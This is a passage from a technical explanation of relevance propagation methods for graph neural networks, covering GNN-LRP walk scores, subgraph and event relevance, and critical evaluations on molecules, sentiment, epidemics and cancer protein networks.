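R(j,K,L,…) = Σₖ [λ(J,K) · hⱼ · ŵⱼₖ / Σᵢ λ(I,K) · hᵢ · ŵᵢₖ] · R(k,L,…)

Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for neurons, the features within a node. R(k,L,…) is the relevance that reached neuron k of node K along the later part of the walk, and R(j,K,L,…) is the part that continues to neuron j of node J. The weight ŵ is w + γw⁺, as in LRP-γ. The sum in the denominator runs over every neuron i in every node I connected to K, so the fraction is neuron j's share of what neuron k received. Finally, we add up the relevance of all the neurons in the walk's starting node.

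GNN-LRP differs from ordinary LRP only in the outer sum. Neuron j receives relevance only from the neurons of K, the next node on the walk, rather than from every node it sends messages to. Other walks carry the remaining relevance. If the network has no biases, the relevance of all the walks adds up to the output.

The rule keeps a separate number for each neuron because the total relevance on each link does not always identify the walks. Suppose node B has two features, the first derived entirely from node A and the second entirely from node D. Node C uses only the first feature and node E only the second, because the neurons that would respond to the other feature are switched off. The actual walks are then A→B→C and D→B→E. But if each of the four links carries a relevance of 1, the totals fit A→B→E and D→B→C equally well. The layer-by-layer scores of Schwarzenberg and colleagues are therefore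 not enough to recover the walks in general, although they come from the same kind of backward pass.

In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) write each step of the rule as a matrix of shares, with one entry for each pair of neurons. A walk's relevance is the product of the matrices along it, applied to the relevance of the last node. They also define neuron-level walks, which fix one neuron in each node, so an ordinary walk's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all the neuron-level walks inside it.

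With γ = 0, GNN-LRP is the same as GNN-GI. As in ordinary LRP, raising γ can bring the total closer to the output when biases are negative. In the example with biases of −1, the output is 8, and the total falls from 12 with GNN-GI to 9.6 with LRP-γ, using γ = 1 and including the bias in the denominator. In the original example, γ makes no difference because each node has only one feature, so all the contributions to a neuron have the same weight, which cancels.

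When γ is above zero, the scores are not terms of the output's Taylor expansion. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that GNN-LRP does not correspond to a particular Taylor expansion, and justify it with deep Taylor decomposition. This again assumes that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a roughly constant factor. That assumption failed in the two-input network earlier, and dividing the output among walks does not make it hold.

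The assumption helps explain why the rule applies γ to each weight. If we applied γ to a neighbor's total contribution to neuron k instead, the relevance would no longer be an activation times a factor, and the derivation could not continue to the next layer. Schnake and colleagues avoid this by giving every pair of neurons its own copy of the connection.

γ was chosen separately for each network: 2 and 1 in the two layers of a GIN, 3 in a GCN for movie reviews, and 0.5 in an early block of an image classifier, halving in each later block. The practical reason to use GNN-LRP is that, in tests, it did better than GNN-GI on every network for which the two differed.

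For a GIN, the rule first uses ordinary LRP to take the relevance of node K back through K's own small network to the sum of its neighbors' contributions. It then divides the relevance of each number in that sum among the neighbors in proportion to their contributions, which are their features times the connection strength. This second step doesn't use the small network's weights, because the aggregate step only adds up matching features.

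Spectral networks use several versions of the graph in the same layer, such as one with direct links and one with two-step connections. Their relevance propagation rule adds the contributions from all the versions, so one step of a walk can join nodes that have no direct link.

### Isolating one walk

The rewritten forward pass that gives other LRP scores from ordinary derivatives also works for walks, if we add a mask at each layer:

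H = Q · M + [Q] · (1 − M)

Q holds the rewritten activations of all nodes. The mask M is 1 for the neurons of the chosen node and 0 for all others, and the brackets again mark constants. The forward pass gives the same output as before, but derivatives can flow back only through the chosen node.

To isolate A→B→A, we keep node A in the second layer and node B in the first. The output becomes

6 + 3 + x_A + x_B

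where x_A and x_B are the two input features. The 6 is the constant value of B in the second layer, and the 3 is what A received from itself. The derivative with respect to x_A is 1, and multiplying by the feature of 1 gives the walk's relevance of 1. The derivative with respect to x_B is also 1, which gives 2 for B→B→A in the same pass.

Removing a mask adds up the relevance of the walks through all the nodes at that layer. Without the first-layer mask, the derivative with respect to x_A is 2, which is the combined relevance of A→A→A and A→B→A. The same idea works with groups of nodes, so we can first score walks between large parts of a graph and then look inside the parts that matter.

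The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. In a graph of 20 nodes where each node has four connections, including one to itself, there are 20·4³ = 1,280 walks through three layers and 81,920 through six. Faster algorithms avoid listing them all when we need only the total relevance for a group of nodes or the few most relevant walks.

### Where products return

Schnake and colleagues list the graph networks suitable for GNN-LRP, including the original graph neural network, GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE with mean aggregation and spectral networks. They also apply it to the image classifier VGG-16 by treating the positions in an image as nodes of a grid. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) state more generally, in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, that walk scores can be computed for any graph network with a rule that passes relevance from one node to the next through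 a matrix of shares.

A product does not have to be divided if all its factors belong to the same walk, as in SchNet, a network that predicts the properties of molecules. SchNet computes its connection strengths with a small neural network, which turns the distance between two atoms into a filter, a list of numbers that multiply the neighbor's features one by one. The filter depends only on the two atoms that the walk steps between, so the whole product can be assigned to the walk. However, the score does not show how the filter changes with distance, so we cannot use it to predict what would happen if the atoms moved apart. SchNet also lacks the layer structure that LRP-γ requires, so Schnake and colleagues used LRP-0, which makes GNN-LRP and GNN-GI identical for this network.

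Graph attention networks are not on their list. These networks compute each connection strength, called an attention weight, from the features of the nodes, and usually scale the weights so that those arriving at a node add up to 1. One option is to treat the attention weights as constants, as the first extension of LRP to Transformers did, and apply the GCN rule with them as the connection strengths. This has the same drawback as signal-take-all.

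Suppose a node averages two neighbors with values of 4 and 0, giving each an attention weight of 0.5. The result is 2, and if the weights are treated as constants, the first neighbor receives all the relevance. But removing the second neighbor raises the remaining weight to 1 and doubles the result to 4. The second neighbor therefore halved the result, yet every walk through it has a relevance of zero. To give it a share, a rule would have to divide the relevance of each product between the attention weight and the signal, then pass the weight's share back to all the nodes that influenced it, including nodes outside the walk.

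A milder version of this problem affects many GCNs. They divide connection strengths by a number that depends on how many neighbors each node has, so deleting a node changes the strengths of the remaining connections. GNN-LRP treats these strengths as fixed. The relevance of the walks that avoid a node therefore may not match the output after we delete that node, although the two did match in the two-node example.

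Smooth activation functions make the division inexact. In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) applied GNN-LRP to PaiNN and SO3Net, two networks that predict the energy of a group of particles. Both use the SiLU function, which is not piecewise linear, so the relevance of the walks does not add up to the predicted energy. Bonneau and colleagues therefore do not express the scores in units of energy.

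They combine all the walks that visit the same set of particles, in any order, into what physicists call an n-body term. In our two-node example, the one-body terms would be 1 and 2, and the two-body term would be 9. These terms also depend on the surroundings, so the word "body" can be misleading. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* points out that even a graph network with one layer is not equivalent to a sum of pairwise terms, since the network combines all of an atom's incoming messages before making the prediction for that atom.

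Suppose an atom receives messages of 2, 1 and −2 and applies a ReLU to their sum of 1. Under LRP-0, the walk that brought the first message has a relevance of 2. If the third message falls to −4, the ReLU outputs zero and the first walk has no relevance, although neither of its two atoms has changed. Bonneau and colleagues see this dependence on other messages as an advantage. The traditional alternative calculates the energy of small groups of particles in isolation, and it gave noisy and uninformative results for the liquids they studied.

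Networks for graphs that change over time can also include gates. *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation* (2022) explains a network in which a GCN processes the graph at each time step and a GRU combines the results. Relevance passes back through the GRU first, where a gate rule determines how much reaches the graph at each time step. It then passes back through the GCN, which divides it among the nodes.

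## Relevance of subgraphs and of events in changing graphs

A walk through L layers consists of L + 1 nodes, so a graph with M nodes can have up to Mᴸ⁺¹ walks. A graph with 25 nodes can have up to 390,625 walks through three layers and about 150 billion through seven.

A chemist may need only the total relevance of a group of atoms, and someone tracing an epidemic may need only the few most relevant routes of infection. We can compute the total exactly and find the most relevant walks at least approximately without listing every walk.

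### The total relevance of a subgraph

The relevance of a subgraph S is the sum of the relevances of all walks that never leave it. Adding them one by one takes time proportional to |S|ᴸ, where |S| is the number of nodes in S. In July 2022, Xiong and colleagues showed that a single backward pass gives the same total. For each node J in S, it computes

rₗ(J) = Σ Tₗ(J,K) · rₗ₊₁(K), summed over all nodes K in S

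Here rₗ(J) lists the relevance of J's neurons at layer l, and Tₗ(J,K) is the matrix of shares that K's neurons pass back to J's. The backward pass starts with the relevance of the nodes of S in the last layer. At the input layer, we add up the relevance that the nodes of S have received.

GNN-LRP follows one node K at each layer, while this rule adds up all the K in S. The rule works because a·b + a·c equals a·(b + c). Walks that meet at a node have the same options for the remaining steps, so we can add their relevance first and multiply once. Statisticians call this sum-product message passing and use it to compute probabilities in a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. If the shares were probabilities, a subgraph's relevance would be the chance that a particle moving from the output to the input never left the subgraph.

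Suppose we add a node C, with a feature of 3, to the earlier graph of A and B, whose features are 1 and 2. Every node links to itself and to the others with strength 1. Each node then has a value of 6 after the first layer and 18 after the second, and the output is 54. To score the subgraph of A and B, we start with their second-layer relevances of 18 each and ignore C's.

Each first-layer node supplied a third of every second-layer node, so A and B each receive a relevance of 6 + 6 = 12 in the first layer. At the input, A supplied 1/6 of each first-layer node and B supplied 2/6, so they receive 4 and 8. The subgraph's relevance is therefore 4 + 8 = 12, which is also the output if we delete C.

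The running time is proportional to L·|S|², so doubling the depth only doubles it. The table gives the reported times for subgraphs of five nodes.

| Data and network depth | Listing the walks | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, 3 layers | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| Artificial graphs, 5 layers | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| Artificial graphs, 7 layers | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| MUTAG molecules, 3 layers | 4.2 s | 0.029 s |
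| Movie-review sentences, 3 layers | 316 s | 0.030 s |
| Reddit discussions, 5 layers | failed | 0.195 s |

"Failed" means the program ran out of memory or took more than six minutes. For seven layers, message passing was about 14,500 times faster.

### Counting walks that leave the subgraph

A subgraph can matter because it is enough to produce the prediction or because the prediction may fail without it. The definition above covers only the first case, because it ignores any walk that includes a node outside the subgraph. Xiong and colleagues therefore also propose a discounted version, which multiplies a walk's relevance by a number α between 0 and 1 for each of its nodes outside the subgraph, and leaves out walks that never enter the subgraph.

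For the subgraph of A and B, α = 0 gives the original score of 12. With α = 1, every walk counts in full except the one that stays on C, so the score is 54 − 3 = 51. Deleting A and B would lower the output by the same amount. With α = 0.5, the score is 27.75. Message passing can compute all of these scores because the discount only adds a factor to each step.

The best α depended on the data. In artificial graphs where a small pattern determined the class and the rest was random, values near 0 worked best for finding the pattern. For molecules and movie reviews, a larger α sometimes gave a better ranking of the nodes. When each method used its best α, GNN-LRP beat three simpler methods in six of eight comparisons. Xiong and colleagues left how to choose α in advance to future work.

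### Searching for the most relevant walks

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues adapted the same idea to find individual walks by replacing the sum over possible next steps with a maximum. The relevance of a walk between single neurons is a product of shares, multiplied by the relevance of the last neuron. The search works backward from the output and stores, for each neuron, the best path to the output and that path's product. At the input layer, the largest stored product belongs to the best walk.

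This max-product search requires non-negative factors, because multiplying by a negative number would turn the largest product into the smallest. The search therefore ranks walks by absolute relevance, then discards those with negative relevance. With LRP-γ and γ of at least 0.2, more than half of the top walks were positive in the graphs tested, so the search rarely has to find more than twice as many walks as needed.

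To find the second-best walk, the search divides the remaining walks into L + 1 groups by the layer at which they first differ from the best one. It finds the best walk in each group, mostly from stored results, and repeats this until it has enough walks. If each node has at most N neurons and the search examines K walks, the time grows as L·M²·N² + K·L²·M·N, which is polynomial.

For one small artificial graph, the search found the top 100 neuron-level walks in 3.4 seconds, while listing every walk took more than three hours and gave the same ranking. But the first 54 walks had almost identical relevance and ran through the same two neurons in different nodes, so a list of the top ten would have been arbitrary.

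People usually want walks between nodes, but the search for these is only approximate. A node-level walk adds up many neuron-level walks, and the best next node can depend on which neurons the rest of the walk uses. Suppose node B has two neurons, which would receive relevances of 5 and 0 from node K, or 3 and 3 from node L. The search chooses L because its total is higher. But if all of the first neuron's input came from node A and none of the second's did, A→B→K would have a relevance of 5 and A→B→L only 3, so the search would have discarded the more relevant walk.

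The choice would be safe if both of B's neurons divided their relevance among the lower nodes in the same proportions. Xiong and colleagues found that these proportions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 (where 1 means identical proportions) on all four data sets. When checked against complete listings for ten graphs per data set, the approximate search was generally accurate when γ was at least 0.2. It was inaccurate for LRP-0, which limits its use for networks such as SchNet, to which Schnake and colleagues could apply only LRP-0.

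The main test simulated a disease spreading among 1,000 people over four time steps. A graph network predicted with 82.5% accuracy who would become infected, close to the best possible 83.1%. The true chain of infection was among the five most relevant walks in 94% of cases. Chains built from the links with the highest integrated gradients scores did clearly worse.

Finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds, and finding the top 25 took 1.2 seconds. Xiong and colleagues estimate that listing every walk would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, but this must include sequences of people who never met. The graphs had about four links per person, so if we worked backward from the person in question along actual links and allowed for self-connections, we would have only about 5⁴ = 625 walks to check. The search is more useful for dense graphs and deep networks.

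### Relevance as a probability that can be negative

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*, turn the comparison with probability into a general definition. They scale the relevances of all walks to add up to 1 and define three quantities, here applied to the graph that has only A and B:

- Joint relevance is the total for all walks that pass through each of several chosen places. The walks that start at A and pass through B in the first layer are A→B→A and A→B→B. Their relevances add up to 2 out of 12, or 1/6.
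- Marginal relevance is the total for all walks through one place. For B in the first layer it is 6/12, or 1/2.
- Conditional relevance is the joint relevance divided by the marginal relevance of the condition. Given that a walk passes through B in the first layer, the relevance of starting at A is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

These definitions apply to any set of neurons in any layers, and message passing can compute the relevances they define. The relevance of a subgraph is a joint relevance, and so is an ordinary LRP score, which is the joint relevance of one input and one output. To include recurrent networks, we unroll them and carry each input forward unchanged to the step where the network uses it.

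Unlike probabilities, relevances can be negative, so a part can have more relevance than the whole and a conditional relevance can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. This becomes a serious problem when the marginal relevance we divide by is near zero. Suppose an input receives 0.50 through one hidden neuron and −0.49 through another. Its marginal relevance is 0.01, and the conditional relevances of the two neurons, given this input, are 50 and −49. Changing the −0.49 to −0.51 reverses both signs, giving −50 and 51.

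If the two contributions cancel exactly, the definition sets both conditional relevances to zero, although the joint relevances are 0.5 and −0.5. The rule that joint relevance equals conditional relevance times marginal relevance then fails, since it gives 0 instead of 0.5. This cannot happen with probabilities, because an event with zero probability has no parts with positive probability. When the total is small, the joint relevances are therefore safer to report than the conditional relevances, which divide by that total.

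The propagation rules contain the same kind of division. Xiong and colleagues require each neuron's sum to be positive, but the sum can still be tiny, so contributions that nearly cancel get very large shares. The framework leaves biases out of the division, which helps keep the total at 1.

To show why conserving total relevance matters, the researchers trained a recurrent network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the class. With normalized shares, step 80 received by far the most relevance. Without normalization, relevance grew enormously toward the earliest steps. But the unnormalized version used an α–β rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which multiplies the total by 1.5 at each layer. Standard LRP already avoids this by requiring α − β = 1, so the test supports conservation in general but doesn't show that this framework improves on standard LRP.

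The evidence for joint relevance is more specific. For two groups of neurons in different layers, the researchers measured the interaction as

f(all) − f(without group 1) − f(without group 2) + f(without both)

The interaction between two groups is zero if their effects add up. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured interactions. Adding the groups' separate LRP scores gave 0.46, and occluding both groups together gave 0.20. For interactions among three layers, the correlation for joint relevance fell to 0.45, but those for the other methods were near zero. The other methods were at a disadvantage because neither measures interactions.

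For channels in the image classifier VGG-16, joint relevance reached 0.53, while the other methods reached at most 0.04. When the researchers instead clustered similar positions in the image, joint relevance had only a small lead over occlusion, 0.40 to 0.34.

### Why the graph module misses chains of events

Joint relevance is useful for graphs that change over time, where a prediction can depend on a chain of events. In a second paper, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) apply it to event-based temporal graph networks. An event links two nodes at a particular time, as when two people meet or one government threatens another.

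In these networks, a recurrent module gives each node a memory (a list of numbers) and updates it after every event that involves the node. To make a prediction, a graph module combines the memories of neighboring nodes, or just copies them, and a final layer computes the output.

At each event, both nodes receive a message made from their two memories and the event's features, such as its type and time. A GRU then combines the message with each node's old memory. Suppose Ann meets Ben on Monday, Ben meets Cara on Tuesday, and Cara meets Dan on Wednesday. Wednesday's message to Dan contains Cara's memory, which reflects Ben's and, through Ben's, Ann's.

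A graph module with one layer combines Dan's memory with those of the people Dan met, and directly processes only Wednesday's event. If an explanation method treats the memories as fixed inputs, it cannot assign relevance to Monday's or Tuesday's events, even if Ann was the source of the infection. A graph module that only copies memories processes no events.

### Following relevance through the memory

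Xiong and colleagues instead continue the backward pass into the recurrent module. At each event, they split a node's relevance between its old memory and the message, then split the message's share among the two earlier memories and the event's features.

Suppose Dan's final memory has a relevance of 1, and each message passes relevance only to the other person's memory and the event's features.

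| Event | Reaches the message | Passes to the other person's memory | Passes to the event's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, Cara and Dan | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Tuesday, Ben and Cara | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Monday, Ann and Ben | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The relevance missing between rows stays in the old memories. For example, Cara's memory has a relevance of 0.7 after Tuesday's event, of which 0.1 goes to its previous contents and 0.6 to the message.

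The main effect of a meeting is to connect two people's histories, so Xiong and colleagues define an event's relevance as the relevance that passes through its messages, plus any relevance its features receive directly in the graph module. In the example, this gives the events 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, whereas scoring them only by their features would give each 0.1. The event relevances add up to 1.8 because a walk that passes through all three messages counts three times, so they can rank events but do not divide the prediction among them.

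The joint relevance of several events is the total relevance of all walks that pass through a message from each event. For the three meetings it is 0.4, because every walk that reaches Monday's message has passed through the other two. A high joint relevance suggests that the events mattered as a chain.

The method uses signal-take-all for the GRU's gates and treats attention weights the same way. In the infection data described below, masks reduce the chance of transmission. If the network learned to close a gate when both people wore masks, the masks would get no relevance for that effect. The paper does not compare other gate rules.

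### Epidemics, attackers and political events

Xiong and colleagues tested event relevance on two simulated data sets and one real one. They compared it with gradient × input, occlusion and TGNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of events that preserves the prediction. They also tested a version of TGNNExplainer that takes into account the recurrent module, which the original ignores. Scores are averages over lists of different lengths, and higher scores are better.

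| Method | Infection: complete chain found | Attackers: precision | Attackers: recall | Politics: fall when removed | Politics: probability when kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event relevance | 0.844 | 0.874 | 0.535 | 0.098 | 0.173 |
| Messages only | 0.844 | 0.874 | 0.535 | 0.065 | 0.180 |
| Event features only | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.415 | 0.092 | 0.170 |
| Graph module only | 0.104 | – | – | 0.090 | 0.174 |
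| Gradient × input on messages | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.104 | 0.023 | 0.183 |
| Gradient × input on features | 0.125 | 0.290 | 0.171 | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| Occlusion | 0.352 | 0.714 | 0.450 | – | – |
| TGNNExplainer | 0.055 | 0.237 | 0.142 | −0.021 | 0.077 |
| TGNNExplainer with memory | 0.021 | 0.265 | 0.171 | −0.023 | 0.066 |

The infection data came from a simulation of 500 people, five of them infected at the start, with 20 meetings per time step. An infected person passed on the disease with a probability of 0.1 if both people wore masks and 0.9 otherwise. The networks predicted who would be infected, and their accuracy was about 81%, compared with a best possible 84%. An explanation succeeded if its top events included a complete chain from an initially infected person to the person in question. A chain counted as correct if it occurred in more than 5% of repeated simulations.

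Event relevance scored 0.844, while the same propagation rules applied to the graph module alone scored 0.104, which is good evidence that the memory matters. But including the memory was not enough by itself, since gradient × input on the same messages scored only 0.183 and TGNNExplainer did no better when it took the memory into account.

Even event relevance sometimes failed to identify a whole chain. In one case, it gave negative relevance to one of the three meetings through which the disease had reached a person. Joint relevance ranked the correct three meetings first, with a score of 1.13. This score exceeds the total relevance of 1 because other walks had negative relevance. The paper shows a second example, with a chain of two meetings, but does not report how often joint relevance finds the right chain.

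The social-network data contained groups of attackers, each a house-shaped pattern of six links that formed within seven time steps. The neural network was 99% accurate at detecting whether a graph contained any attackers. Occlusion did about as well as event relevance when there was one group, but often failed when there were several, because removing one group does not change the prediction if another remains. Half of the test graphs had more than one group, which explains much of event relevance's lead over occlusion.

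The political data consisted of 468,558 events from 2018, and the network predicted which of 256 types of event would occur between two parties, with about 33% accuracy. For 50 correct predictions, the researchers removed up to 20 of the top events or kept only those. Event relevance did best in the removal test, lowering the probability by 0.098 on average, but gradient × input did better when only the top events remained.

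The case for following relevance through the memory is much weaker here, because scoring events through the graph module alone gave nearly the same results (0.090 and 0.174). The paper is also inconsistent about this network, because its appendix describes a graph module that only copies memories and so would have no event features to score.

One prediction concerned a United Nations appeal to the Polish legislature on March 22, 2018, which a news article linked to a bill to restrict abortion. Event relevance highlighted demonstrations by Polish citizens against the legislature more than two months earlier. TGNNExplainer's top ten events all came from the previous two days, and none involved Poland. However, four of the top ten for event relevance were unrelated United Nations events from January 1, the first day in the data. They may rank highly because they were the first to enter an empty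 memory.

Explaining one political prediction took about 20 minutes with event relevance, 5 minutes with gradient × input and 10 seconds with TGNNExplainer. The TGNNExplainer figure excludes the time to train its helper network. Occlusion would have taken about 325 days, because it runs the network again for every event.

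## Tests of graph explanations

Deletion tests for text remove words in order of relevance and record how the output changes. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake and colleagues adapt this to graphs with two tasks. The goal of the first is to raise the output as quickly as possible while adding nodes to an empty graph. The goal of the second is to change the output as little as possible while removing nodes from the full graph. They score the first task by the average output over all steps, and the second by the output's average distance from its original value. A good explanation gives a high score for adding and a low one for removing.

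### Adding and removing nodes

In the earlier graph, nodes A, B and C have features of 1, 2 and 3. Adding C, then B, then A produces outputs of 3, 20 and 54, which average 25.7. Adding them in the opposite order produces 1, 12 and 54, which average 22.3.

Choosing the next node requires an estimate of the relevance of any group of nodes. For methods that score nodes, the estimate is the sum of the scores in the group. For methods that score links, it is the sum of the scores of links inside the group, and for GNN-LRP, the sum of the scores of walks that stay inside it. In the example, the node scores are 9, 18 and 27, so the estimate for A and B is 9 + 18 = 27. The scores of the walks inside A and B add up to 12, which is the actual output without C. But both kinds of score put the nodes in the same order here, so they would do equally well in the test.

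Adding one node at a time can miss nodes that matter only together. Suppose nodes A and B raise the output by 10 together but not at all separately, while node C raises it by 1. The search adds C first, even if the explanation scores the pair correctly. To reduce this problem, Schnake and colleagues sometimes choose a node by its individual score instead.

They compared GNN-LRP with node scores, with GNN-GI (which scores walks by gradient × input) and with GNNExplainer. Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer in 2019. It gives every link a mask value between 0 and 1, multiplies the link's strength by that value, and optimizes the values to preserve or maximize the prediction. Links that keep high values form the explanation. The method usually also penalizes large masks, because otherwise it could keep every link that helps. It doesn't need a propagation rule, but it needs a new optimization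 for each prediction, and the result can depend on the random starting values.

The table gives some of the scores. The GIN and the spectral network classified artificial graphs by how they had grown. Schnake and colleagues treated VGG-16, the image classifier, as a graph network on a 14-by-14 grid.

| Network and task | Gradient × input, nodes | LRP, nodes | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random |
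|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, adding | 2.96 | 3.60 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| GIN, removing | 3.96 | 3.20 | 3.22 | 2.85 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Spectral network, adding | −0.87 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, adding | 19.34 | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| Sentiment, removing | 21.43 | 21.16 | 20.72 | 20.12 | 20.37 | 22.89 |
| SchNet, dipole moment, adding | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
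| VGG-16, adding | 9.46 | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | – | 7.90 |
| VGG-16, removing | 10.02 | 6.67 | 7.78 | 6.05 | – | 11.47 |

GNN-LRP was best or joint best in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was adding words in the sentiment task, where GNNExplainer scored slightly better. The published scores have no margins of error, so differences as small as 3.92 against 3.81 may not mean much.

The SchNet results suggest that walks are useful, especially for the dipole moment. For the energy, the differences were tiny: 10.47 for walks, 10.41 for GNNExplainer and 10.39 for node scores. The results can't be used to compare propagation rules, because only LRP-0 was available for SchNet, and with that rule GNN-LRP equals GNN-GI.

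On VGG-16, most of GNN-LRP's advantage over node-level gradient × input comes from the LRP rule. In the removal task, switching from gradient × input to LRP improves the node-level result from 10.02 to 6.67, and switching from nodes to walks improves it only slightly more, to 6.05. Someone who needs only a ranking of image regions may therefore gain little from computing walks.

### What the walks showed in sentences and molecules

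The sentiment network was a two-layer GCN that took each sentence as input, represented as a tree of grammatical links. GNN-LRP showed that the network relied on combinations of words, such as "best movies" for a positive rating and "boring pictures" for a negative one. Schnake and colleagues compared the network with a model that ignores word order. That model counted "like" as positive even after "didn't", while the graph network handled the phrase correctly.

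The explanations also revealed mistakes by the network. In a sarcastic sentence that the network misclassified as positive, the relevant walks covered only short phrases such as "more entertained", so the network did not take the wider context into account. In another sentence, it counted the name Hugh Grant as positive and Sandra Bullock as negative. Averaging the relevance of each walk over the whole data set exposed a similar bias toward the name "Lewis", without anyone inspecting individual heatmaps.

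Schnake and colleagues trained SchNet on 110,000 molecules to predict energy and dipole moment. They defined energy so that molecules with strong bonds have high values. In paracetamol, the bonds of the aromatic ring and other higher-order bonds contributed strongly to the predicted energy, while regions with single bonds contributed negatively. Across 1,000 molecules, the average contribution rose from single to double to triple bonds, as chemists would expect. SchNet is not given bond types, but it is given the distances between atoms, and higher-order bonds are generally shorter.

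For the dipole moment, contributions changed gradually from one electrical pole of the molecule to the other. Walks across one link showed the poles most clearly, and walks across three links partly offset them. These patterns make chemical sense, but an explanation could do so without reflecting how the network works. The node-removal scores are therefore better evidence that GNN-LRP describes SchNet.

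### Planted signals and disease networks

In May 2026, Higgins and colleagues compared LRP-ε with saliency (the size of the plain gradient), integrated gradients and GNNExplainer. Their paper, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, begins with artificial graphs of 8 to 12 nodes in which the class depends on known nodes:

- a needle, where one node determines the class
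- a hub, where a central node and its neighbors carry the signal
- a pathway of five connected nodes
- a cascade of five nodes whose values rise along a chain

The networks classified all their test graphs correctly. The table gives the share of absolute relevance that each method assigned to the signal nodes, averaged over 20 graphs.

| Signal | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP-ε |
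|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Spreading relevance evenly would score 0.42 in the pathway and cascade graphs, and saliency and GNNExplainer did only slightly better. Saliency was best at ranking the needle first, doing so in every graph, compared with 70% of graphs for LRP and integrated gradients.

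However, this design favors methods that multiply by the input, because the signal nodes have large values and the other nodes contain only weak noise. Suppose a network weighted all 12 nodes of a cascade graph equally. The signal values of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 add up to 5, while the absolute values of the seven noise nodes add up to about 1.7. Gradient × input would still assign 5/6.7 of the relevance, or 75%, to the signal nodes. This is close to LRP's 77%, so the score may reflect the data more than what the network learned.

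Higgins and colleagues also compared LRP rules. On the hub, pathway and cascade graphs, LRP-ε and LRP-γ assigned 87% to 98% of absolute relevance to the signal nodes, but the z+ rule assigned only 56% to 59%. This may be because the implementation's z+ rule replaces negative inputs with zero. Signal nodes have negative values in one of the two classes, so the rule cannot assign them any relevance there.

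The researchers then trained a network to distinguish 1,109 breast tumor samples from 113 samples of normal tissue. Each node represented a protein, its feature was the activity of the corresponding gene, and the links came from STRING, a database of protein interactions. The network's balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 89.7%.

No one knows the correct explanation here, so the researchers examined four well-known cancer genes. For each gene, they divided the average relevance of the gene and its direct neighbors by the average relevance of all other proteins. A ratio above 1 means relevance is concentrated around the gene.

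| Gene | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP-ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| TP53 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| MYC | 2.2 | 11.2 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| ESR1 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

The paper describes LRP's ratios as ranging from 1.6 to 2.9, but that range leaves out BRCA1. The averages also depend on a few proteins with very high scores. If we pick one protein from a gene's neighborhood and one from outside it, the neighborhood protein has the higher LRP score only 37% to 39% of the time. The figure is 26% to 29% for integrated gradients and 56% to 60% for saliency.

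### Do high-scoring hubs reflect biology?

Higgins and colleagues noticed that relevance often peaked in the neighborhood of a cancer gene instead of at the gene itself, and compared this to the eye of a storm. But integrated gradients gave all four genes a score of exactly zero, and LRP gave BRCA1 zero as well. Both methods give zero to any node whose input is zero, so missing activity data for these genes would produce the same pattern. Saliency, which does not multiply by the input, gave high scores to TP53 and ESR1.

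The researchers used this pattern to define a hub score, which compares relevance one or two links from a protein with relevance farther away. They ranked about 11,000 proteins by this score. With LRP, TP53 came 1,253rd and BRCA1 5,479th, near the middle. With integrated gradients, they came 79th and 900th. A weighted combination of methods raised them to 5th and 72nd, but the best weights gave LRP no influence. These two were among the four genes that had inspired the hub score, so their high ranks are weak evidence that it would find unknown cancer genes.

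Hub proteins could score high because of graph structure alone. The network adds up the messages from all neighbors, so a protein with 500 partners enters 500 sums in the first layer and reaches the output by many more walks than a protein with five. LRP can correctly assign such a protein a large contribution to the prediction even if the protein has nothing to do with cancer.

The evidence is mixed on whether combining methods reduces the bias toward well-connected proteins. Higgins and colleagues conclude that it does. A protein's number of links explained 20% of the variance in hub scores from integrated gradients, 2% for the combined score and less than 0.1% for LRP. But these figures measure how well a straight line fits the scores, which are meant to rank proteins. The rank correlation between hub score and number of links was 0.72 for integrated gradients and 0.79 for the best combination,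 so the combined ranking followed the number of links more closely.

LRP's near-zero figure doesn't show that its hubs are biologically meaningful either. Proteins involved in metabolism and detoxification were modestly over-represented among its top 100, a pattern that Higgins and colleagues judged less relevant to cancer than the one from the combined scores. They call for comparisons with proteins that have the same number of links, and for independent biological tests. If TP53 scored far above other proteins with as many links, the number of links could not explain its score.

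### Benchmarks that include LRP

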